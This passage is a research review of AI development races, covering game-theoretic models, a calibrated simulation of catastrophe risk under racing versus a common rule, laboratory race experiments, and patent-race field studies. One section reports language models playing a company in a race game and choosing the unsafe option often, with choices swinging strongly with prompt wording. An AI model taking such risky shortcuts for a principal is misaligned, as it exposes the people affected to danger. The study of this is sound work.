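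The countries can also escape the dilemma by watching each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and if either country accelerates, both do so permanently from the next round. If we ignore profits before AGI and assume a 10 percent chance that it arrives in each round, a country that accelerates by surprise gains 10 percent of 12, or 1.2, but still loses 8. Cooperation fails only if the chance per round is more than two thirds. A round is the time a country needs to notice and respond, so cooperation is hardest when a single research jump could finish the race within that time.

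Below the lower cutoff in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face neither a coordination problem nor a prisoner's dilemma. The public may still want them to slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster. Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem, which hidden progress can turn into something close to a prisoner's dilemma. With a hazard of 12 percent and a lag of more than 11 months, both firms would prefer pacing together, but each would gain by secretly racing.

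An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This plausibly explains how a state responds to a rival that is already racing, but it doesn't show that the state would reject a pause that both sides observed. If nobody builds the technology during a pause, a state that keeps to it isn't defeated. It would gain by breaking the pause only if the expected benefit of winning safely outweighed the expected harm of disaster. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good would gain only if the risk of catastrophe were below 20 percent.

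Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she also questions the common assumption that developers can't coordinate to limit the risk. In the models, whether rivals race or slow together depends heavily on whether each side can verify what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

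## Calibrated simulation: how much speed the contest adds

Earlier models show whether a prize or a shared danger speeds developers up or slows them down, but not by how much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan simulates a detailed scenario to find how much faster three identical developers go when they race than under a common rule. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power (compute) to devote to capability research. Neither capability nor the reward for being slightly ahead ever jumps in this model, but progress speeds up a great deal, and most of the danger comes near the end.

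### The climb and its dangers

Gan's capability index F, which climbs from 0 to 1 as described earlier, grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is the developer's compute and x is the share it spends on capability research. The productivity of research, φ(F), rises tenfold over the climb because better models help more with research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

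A developer that cuts its research share reaches the later stages with more compute, which reduces the delay. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the climb from 18 months to 22. With constant compute, the climb would take more than 25 months, according to the equations in a companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

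(h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at capability F, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the growth rate of F, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each developer spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research, and a month of this work cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. H is the total hazard over the whole climb in capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

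In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the climb takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if developers spend half their compute on capability research. Gan took both figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group. He assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability index, which developers cross in the last three months. Under these assumptions, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, a rate that would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

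### What a month of delay is worth

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves developers exposed to state hazard for longer. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning the fall in H from finishing one month later. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026. The value of a month is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Without any safety learning, the value of a month would be negative at every speed, so nobody would have a reason to slow down.

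Developer A compares this benefit with what it loses by waiting. A month's delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent through interest. It also lowers A's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces the payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But A's research creates only a third of the danger, so delaying alone removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three developers would. A will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three is worth at least three times 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, or 8.3 percent.

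A common rule delays all three together. Nobody's chance of winning changes and the whole fall in danger counts, so another month is worthwhile whenever its value exceeds 0.25 percent. In symbols, the two hurdles are

Racing: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Common rule: r

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could gain, which Gan sets at one half. κ is a measure of decisiveness. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so with Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.

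### Racing against a common rule

The table shows where developers stop under different incentives. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff and ignores harm to everyone else. (The 37 months come from applying his formula for arrival dates.)

| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of climb | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
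| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. This gap comes from the contest for the prize and from each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for the other two. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each developer first counts all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the last 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

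The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Neglect triples A's private gain from finishing a month sooner, from 2.75 to 8.3 percent. Without the contest, neglect triples only the 0.25 percent in interest. Removing either force alone slows developers drastically, so most of the slowdown is attributed to whichever is removed first.

Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the κ that makes them do so, so none of these percentages measures how strong the contest is in reality. Interest and neglect account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and the contest had to supply the rest. The 18 months are therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months are a result. This method would attribute developers' speed to the prize even if they race because they think their systems are safe.

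The race is also very sensitive to κ. Halving it cuts the racing share from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the racing share to its maximum of 95 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

### How the shape of the climb matters

Almost all the time that the common rule adds comes early. In Gan's equations, at a research share of 0.06 percent, about 64 of the 69 months are spent in the lower half of the capability index and about 5 in the upper half. At full speed, the lower half takes 15 months and the upper half takes 3. The AI Futures Project criticises constant compute shares for this reason. It thinks time is most valuable late in capability progress, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

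Early months are still valuable in Gan's model because everything developers learn from weak systems also protects against strong ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests this assumption for a single developer that pauses for 12 months. If knowledge keeps its full value, the best time to pause is at the start, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If knowledge instead loses half its value over the climb and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time is month nine, and the chance falls only to 27 percent. Gan didn't repeat this test for the race, but if knowledge fades, the common rule's 5.8 percent is probably too low.

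The mix of state and step hazard matters less within the range Gan tested. Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 4.6 percent when state hazard makes up a quarter of the danger at full speed and 7.0 percent when it makes up three quarters. Slowing down helps less in the second case because waiting adds more exposure.

The length of the climb has a larger effect on racing. In the next table, κ stays at 0.075 and the chance of catastrophe at a 50 percent research share stays at 75 percent.

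| Length at a 50% research share | Share chosen in a race | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe in race | Length under common rule | Chance under common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26.0 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
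| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

A shorter climb concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous. At a 50 percent share, a month's delay adds 6.4 percent through exposure in the nine-month case and 2.6 percent in the 18-month case. The benefit from extra knowledge is about 11 percent in both. Delay is therefore worth less in the nine-month case, and developers race harder. Fast progress can intensify a race even without a research jump.

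When the climb at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50 percent share. In the nine-month case, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 percent and then falls. Suppose we set κ so that the gain from speed exactly balances the danger at 50 percent. If a developer sped up slightly, the gain from going faster still would exceed the danger, so it would keep accelerating to the maximum. If it slowed slightly, it would have a reason to keep slowing. The 50 percent share is then worse than the shares on either side, so developers would not stay there. Gan cites forecasts with medians from 9 to 18 months, so the real climb could well be too short for his main calibration.

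### Publication, more developers and restraint by one

If every developer had to publish each capability finding immediately, spillovers would be complete and all three developers would work from the same frontier. A couldn't get ahead by doing more research, so the contest would disappear. A's research would also have only a third as much effect on its arrival date, because the shared frontier depends on the average of all three efforts. A's private gain from speed would then shrink to match its share of the danger, so neglect would disappear too. The average research share would fall to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

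In the standard spillover model, complete leakage only halved each firm's research. Gan's result is much stronger because a catastrophe would hit all of his developers, and nothing they earn before the climb ends affects their choice. Real developers would also share their research less completely. If a delay in publishing gave a developer a three-month head start, its odds of beating each rival would rise by 25 percent. Developers would also gain by keeping some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

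Adding developers makes each one race harder in the main version of Gan's model. With two developers, each chooses a research share of 11 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, the share rises to 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. With four or five, each chooses the maximum share, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. Each added developer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms.

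This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that total danger at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. Under this assumption, each developer's system becomes less dangerous as others join, so the developer has less reason to be careful. If the danger per developer is fixed instead, research shares can fall as developers join, but total danger still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one developer to five.

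One developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If A alone drops its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule. Most of this reduction comes from A's own restraint, since the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the others didn't respond.

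The size of the prize determines whether rivals slow down. When A is far behind, a head start matters more between the other two, which encourages speed. But each also has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. Gan set the prize at exactly three times what a loser keeps. In a three-way race, a small amount of restraint by A makes the others slow down if the prize is larger than that and speed up if it is smaller.

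Requiring more safety work reduces risk less when developers respond by speeding up. Gan raises the issue because a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers safety audits but not speed. In his model, if every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety and capability research stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent. But racing developers respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, which brings the chance to 54 percent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance is 4.1 percent.

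### How good are the inputs?

The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast capabilities will climb and how hard it will be to make AI safe. Gan chose most of the other inputs himself and compares several of them with evidence in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

| Input | Value | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
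| Length of climb at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project | Forecast medians of 9 to 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project | Survey medians of 5 to 10% among AI researchers, not specific to a full-speed climb |
| Chance after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project, for a different policy | None |
| Number of developers | 3 | AI Futures Project | Depends on who counts as a frontier developer |
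| Capability research share | 50% | Assumed | About 50 to 75% of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 |
| Safety research share | 5% | Assumed | About 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026 |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed | Similar growth in Anthropic's compute spending from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Prize's share of total value | 50% | Assumed | None |

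The 40 percent figure is the weakest input because it determines how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project gave it for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan applied it to a 12-month pause at the start of the climb, with no growth in compute. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) doubts that a similar system would currently work, because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe and companies would be under pressure to continue.

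If safety research were a quarter less productive, the racing developers in Gan's simulation would use the maximum research share and face an 89 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would still lower that chance to 7.4 percent.

The contest's share of the gap depends more on the chance of catastrophe at full speed than on the other inputs. When Gan varies the others one at a time, removing the contest first closes between 83 and 96 percent of the gap. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, removing the contest first closes only 69 percent, and the average over both orders is 44 percent, so neglect matters more than the prize. If developers believe the chance is below about 12 percent, interest and neglect alone push them past a 50 percent research share, so they race even without a prize.

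Every version assumes that developers can't change speed when a rival pulls ahead or slows down, so Gan's results don't rule out the kind of mutual pacing that Fudenberg and Koh found. Every version also assumes that danger ends when the climb does. Compute keeps doubling under the common rule, reaching almost 2,900 times its starting level after 69 months. By then, 0.06 percent of a developer's compute would be more than all it had at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for such growth while capability barely moved.

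The version with at most 12 months' delay is closer to what people have proposed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research at 15 percent of compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months for a developer that starts with 64 percent of its compute on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and Gan's 47 percent chance of catastrophe is also discouraging.

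A longer delay would give foreign developers time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. If the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's own development safer, such as a monthly limit on risk, increase the danger to the world. These rules slow the leader late in development, so the follower catches up when both systems are highly capable.

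## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Gan had to assume how strongly developers respond to a prize and to each other. In a laboratory, researchers can set the prize and the lead and observe what people do. The participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for a few dollars, so their choices are better evidence about whether the models describe human reasoning than about what a company would do.

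### Patent races in the laboratory

In *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), David Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model of a race that depends partly on luck. Contrary to the model, leaders invested no more than close followers, and followers kept investing even when they were far behind. Participants who were tied invested more near the finish, as the model predicted, but perhaps only because participants in general invested more as they progressed.

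A race without luck is an easier test for the theory, because a follower can see exactly how far behind it is. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 such races with 94 participants in Montreal. In each round, each player chose to advance by zero, one or two points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 tokens. The first to reach 16 points won 20 tokens, worth five Canadian dollars. If both invested in the same round, each gained an extra point as a spillover from the other's research. Players could see each other's points, costs and earlier choices.

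The design closely follows the model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which players learn of a rival's steps after a delay. In that model, a player two points behind should quit and the leader should carry on at the cheap pace. The table shows what players in the experiment did when the gap was small.

| Gap in points | Followers investing nothing | Followers at full speed | Leaders at full speed |
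|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, for all three gaps | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers gave up, but at a larger gap than the theory predicts. When they were five or more points behind, about 94 percent of their choices matched the prediction. Chasing rarely worked, since players who started with a lead won about 95 percent of the time. Leaders also kept spending when they could have cut back. In long races that began with a two-point gap, pairs wasted 20 percent of what they could have earned together, while the theory predicts no waste.

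Participants played closer to the theory with practice. Among those who played five short races and then five long ones, the share of choices that matched the clear-cut predictions rose from 50 to 68 percent. Among those who played the long races first, it rose from 44 to 52 percent. The early races may be a better guide to how frontier developers behave, since developers don't get ten practice races.

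Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they received a spillover. However, a spillover occurred only if both players had invested, so the pattern may just mean that players who were already investing kept doing so. A treatment without spillovers would have settled this.

*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with no finishing line and several prizes. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched as leader. Participants reacted to these changes much less than the theory predicts. In most treatments a leader became entrenched, and investment was highest when rivals were close. The results therefore support the models' general account of close races more than their exact predictions about when a firm quits.

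The reward for pulling ahead also matters. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) had pairs of participants act as firms that advanced one step at a time, and varied how strongly the two firms competed for customers. Tougher competition lowers profits when the firms are level, so taking a one-step lead raises profit by more. Under tougher competition, participants who were level invested more. Laggards invested less, as we would expect if catching up had become less valuable. This experiment comes close to varying a payoff jump, but each research step stayed the same size.

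People can also cooperate in a race, at least for a while. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment in which D. B. Silipo let players choose between joint and independent research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Both results fit the models of pacing, in which a leader has to give up its lead to cooperate and players are more tempted to cheat when a valuable goal is close.

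Progress was random in the races run by Zizzo and by Breitmoser and colleagues, and steady in those run by Kassab and Xie. We can't isolate the effect of research jumps by comparing these experiments, because they also differ in costs, prizes and finishing rules.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

None of these races involved danger. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added danger in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They paired online participants, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The players could see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

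The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 experimental currency units (ECU), worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned ECU in each round. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

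A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback. In a tie, each player faced its own risk.

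A loser faced no risk and kept its small earnings whether or not the winner had a setback. In *Racing to the Precipice*, losers are this indifferent to the winner's safety only when enmity is at its maximum. The danger in the experiment is like a product failure that ruins the company responsible, rather than a catastrophe that ruins everyone, so the results don't show whether people slow down to avoid a shared disaster.

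The next table compares expected earnings in ECU under the game's rules with how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Both always safe | One unsafe choice against a safe rival | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 59 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 102 | 49 | 56% |
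| 90% | 138 | 59 | 97 | 12 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10 percent treatment later, and its participants were more often unsafe, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the treatments ran at different times and drew different people. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between treatments are not statistically significant once nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk are adjusted for.

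The payoffs help explain the weak response to risk. A half-step lead wins the whole prize, so a single unsafe choice against a safe rival turns a tie into a win. Even at the highest risk level, that choice brings only about a 12 percent chance of a setback. The gain from winning instead of tying is so large that multiplying the risk by three or even nine hardly changes the value of one unsafe choice.

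That argument doesn't explain why people kept choosing the unsafe option. At the 90 percent level, a winner who was unsafe as often as the average participant had about a 50 percent chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With strong selection, it predicts that unsafe choices fall from nearly all at 60 percent to almost none at 90 percent, but the participants made no such switch. In the model, a player at the 90 percent level does well by starting safe and then copying the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves the player half a step behind, with modest earnings and no risk.

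### Did falling behind make people less safe?

Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan their analyses of race position in advance. In their fullest statistical model, when both players had just chosen the safe option, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26 percent. If a participant had a 56 percent chance of choosing the unsafe option when level, the chance would be 63 percent when one step behind and 49 percent when one step ahead.

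The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out the participant's first-round choice. It also changes sign in other situations. Among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model that averages over all situations, leaders are also slightly more likely than followers to choose the unsafe option, though the difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

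Everyone in this experiment started level, so a participant could fall behind only by choosing the safe option more often than the rival. Followers were therefore more cautious to begin with, or had at least played more cautiously. Kassab and Xie avoided this problem by assigning the starting leads. A follower with no hope of winning also has a reason unrelated to catching up to choose the unsafe option, because it adds 1.4 ECU to every round's earnings and losers bear no risk. The results are compatible with the argument that laggards have less to lose, but the evidence does not fully support the claim in the paper's title.

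The evidence that people respond to a rival's last choice is better. In the fullest model, when players were level and had just been safe themselves, their odds of making an unsafe choice were 83 percent higher if their rival had just been unsafe. The estimate falls to 33 percent, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in a model that allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, so some of the apparent imitation may come from differences between pairs. Participants' appetite for risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they were unsafe.

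The shape of progress never varied. An unsafe choice always gained half a step on a safe rival, and chance affected only when the race ended and whether the winner had a setback.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

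Some of the models were rigid in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the 10 percent risk level and in almost none at 90 percent, while people's choices barely changed between the two levels. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, but every run of Claude Opus 5 followed one of two.

Part of the difference in diversity comes from how the comparison was designed. The human sample contains 340 people, while the 60 records for each model come from repeatedly giving the same system the same kind of prompt. We would expect one person to vary less over 60 races than 340 people do over one race each. A fairer test would compare people with many models, or with one model under many instructions.

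The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive sought risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's usual rate of unsafe choices is therefore poor evidence of a fixed attitude to safety.

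The effect of race position also depended on the instructions. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, when the instructions did not describe the executive, players in last place made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time and leaders 20 percent. When the instructions described the executive as strongly risk-seeking, players in last place made unsafe choices 50 percent of the time and leaders 63 percent. The reversal may be mechanical, since a copy that has made more unsafe choices is more likely to be in front.

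Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. We don't know how well the seven models would do on the same test.

These results don't show whether OpenAI or Google would skip a test. A company's decision involves executives, investors, lawyers and safety staff, who can disagree with each other and change course. The results are more relevant to a company that lets a language model make such decisions. A sentence in the prompt could then change the company's safety policy, and rivals that used the same model with similar prompts might all make the same choice.

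### What happens when there is no rival

Both AI-race experiments always included a rival, so neither can measure how much competition contributed to the unsafe behaviour. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) varied whether participants faced competition. Participants saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether most of them were yellow or blue underneath. Before guessing, they could reveal tiles at a rate of one per second. If the first seven tiles showed six yellow and one blue, for example, yellow would be the right guess about 88 percent of the time.

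Participants without a rival gained 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one. They had 20 minutes, so quick guesses let them attempt more grids. Other participants played the same grids against the recorded choices of an earlier participant. If that rival had already guessed correctly, they could not gain or lose money on that grid.

Competition led people to reveal fewer tiles and made their guesses less accurate. This is stronger evidence that competition itself reduces checking than the AI-race experiments provide. The participants with a rival had no 20-minute limit, which if anything should have made them more patient. In a second version, people had to solve an arithmetic problem before revealing each tile, so they could compete by working faster, but Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that they did.

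Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player facing a careful rival does best to reveal the same number of tiles or slightly fewer, while a player facing a hasty rival does best to reveal many, because the rival will often be wrong and leave the reward unclaimed. Haste therefore doesn't have to spread when a careless rival's mistake hurts only that rival. The result would be different if the mistake destroyed the prize for everyone. The rivals were recordings, so the experiment couldn't show whether two people would push each other to guess ever sooner.

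Participants received evidence at a steady one tile a second, or as fast as they could do arithmetic. Tiokhin and Derex varied how evenly the colours were split, which changes how much each tile reveals, but they did not compare steady progress with jumps. Their comparison was closer to a payoff jump, because a participant who was slightly later than a correct rival lost the whole reward.

### The missing experiment

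No experiment described here changed only the shape of progress. An experiment that did could have two players compete over 12 rounds, with 100 ECU going to whoever is further ahead at the end and no other earnings for either player. In each round, a player would either run a safety test and advance one step, or skip it and advance 1.5 steps.

In the steady version, players would move exactly those distances. In the version with research jumps, a player who tested would have a 10 percent chance of advancing ten steps and would otherwise stay put. Skipping the test would raise that chance to 15 percent. Average speeds would be the same in both versions. Each skipped test would add three percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wiped out both players' earnings. The experimenters would randomly assign pairs to start level or seven steps apart.

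The table gives the value, in ECU, of skipping one test if both players run all the other tests. Skipping a test adds value by improving the chance of winning and reduces it by adding danger.

| Starting position | Steady: gain | Steady: loss | Jumps: gain | Jumps: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Seven steps ahead | 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Seven steps behind | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

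When progress is steady, level players have an overwhelming reason to skip the test, while a follower seven steps behind can't catch up even by skipping all 12 tests. When progress comes in jumps, the level players no longer have a reason to skip, but the follower does. If people behaved this way, it would support the prediction that luck reduces risk-taking in close races and increases it in lopsided ones.

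The same game could test the other kinds of jump. To remove the payoff jump, the experimenters would keep progress steady and divide the 100 ECU in proportion to steps. A tied player would then gain 1 ECU from skipping one test, instead of 50. To create a jump in danger, they would replace the three points per skipped test with a single 36-point rise when a player passed 14 steps. A player who started tied and skipped every test would add the same total danger as before, but the first four skipped tests would add none.

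First-round choices would give the cleanest comparison, because nobody would have reacted to a rival yet. Later rounds would show what people do when a rival suddenly jumps past them. That can't happen in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, because nobody gains more than half a step in a round.

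## Field studies of patent races: who keeps investing

Companies overtake each other often enough for economists to study what they do next. The best evidence comes from makers of hard disk drives and from drug companies. None of the studies measured safety, but we can use them to judge whether an AI developer that falls behind is likely to keep investing, and so how much time a leader has.

Models of research races make conflicting predictions about a company that has fallen behind. If everyone can see steady progress, the company may quit over a small gap. If the leader is protecting its profits from an old product, as in Reinganum's model, the company behind may try harder than the leader. If luck plays a part, both companies may work hardest when they are level and ease off as the gap widens. *Two Ways to the Top* adds a possible research jump by letting a follower that is far behind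 switch to an unusual, "crazy" technology. Making that technology cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large. It lowers effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind does less harm and pulling far ahead brings less benefit.

These predictions are about effort, which outsiders can rarely see. Most of the studies count results instead, such as new products or patents. A follower that copies the leader can produce more results without working harder.

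### Disk drives: followers that overtake

Disk-drive makers competed mainly on density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Density rose by about 30 percent a year until 1991 and by about 60 percent a year from 1992 to 1997. The industry as a whole progressed steadily, although each firm advanced in steps as it released new drives. A firm that was very late with a drive might find no customers for it, but the first firm to market usually kept its lead only briefly.

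Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied which firms improved their disk drives. As Schroth and Szalay explain in *Cash Breeds Success*, his data run from 1971 to 1988, and he measured a firm's position by how far the density of its drives was from the highest in the industry. Firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when there were many entrants. Firms in those situations had less reason to react to a particular rival, which supports the idea that followers were responding to the race. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), which also found more innovation by challengers.

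However, ordinary product cycles could produce the same pattern. Suppose firm A releases a new drive in even years and firm B in odd years, and each new drive stores data more densely than the other firm's current one. The firm that released last is then the leader, and it never improves its density in the following year, while the follower always does, even though both are working equally hard. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firms entering or leaving, but none of these controls would remove the effect. His result is therefore good evidence that followers stayed in the race, but weaker evidence that they tried harder than leaders.

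Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues (2004), in *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, studied manufacturers worldwide from 1965 to 1998. They too found that one year's leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind them. Laggards also disappeared more slowly than we would expect in a winner-take-all race, and the firms' strategic positions explained little of this.

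The data did fit a process in which each firm's density grows by a random percentage, whatever its current level. Suppose A's best drive is 20 percent denser than B's, and each year each firm has a 50 percent chance of raising its density by 60 percent and otherwise makes no progress, for average growth of 30 percent a year. B has a 25 percent chance of being ahead after one year and a 38 percent chance after five. A is still more likely to lead, but B often overtakes it even when both firms make the same effort.

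Laggards probably lasted because coming second was still profitable. Schroth and Szalay point out that the market rewarded any disk-drive maker that innovated, not only the first. Manufacturers could sell drives that were no longer the best to smaller computer makers. But many laggards eventually left, and the number of manufacturers fell from 86 in 1985 to 20 in 1998.

### New generations and old profits

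The industry also shrank its disks from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. For each new size, a firm had to find a new arrangement of components by trial and error and then build new assembly lines. Manufacturers shared a rough plan of which sizes would come next, so they could foresee the change in rewards.

Established firms were still slow to move. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that only about half ever adopted a new drive size, and that those that did were about two years later than newcomers. The replacement effect could explain the delay, since an incumbent's new drives would take sales from its old ones. Incumbents might also have been worse at developing new products. But they also had an incentive to move early to keep newcomers out.

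To separate these motives, Igami modeled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers switched between the two sizes, then calculated what a firm would earn against any number of rivals. Next, he estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms actually moved to the smaller drives. He then ran simulations in which firms ignored one motive at a time.

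The loss of old sales explained at least 51 percent of the gap between incumbents and newcomers. Incumbents delayed innovating even though they could do it more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to preempt them.

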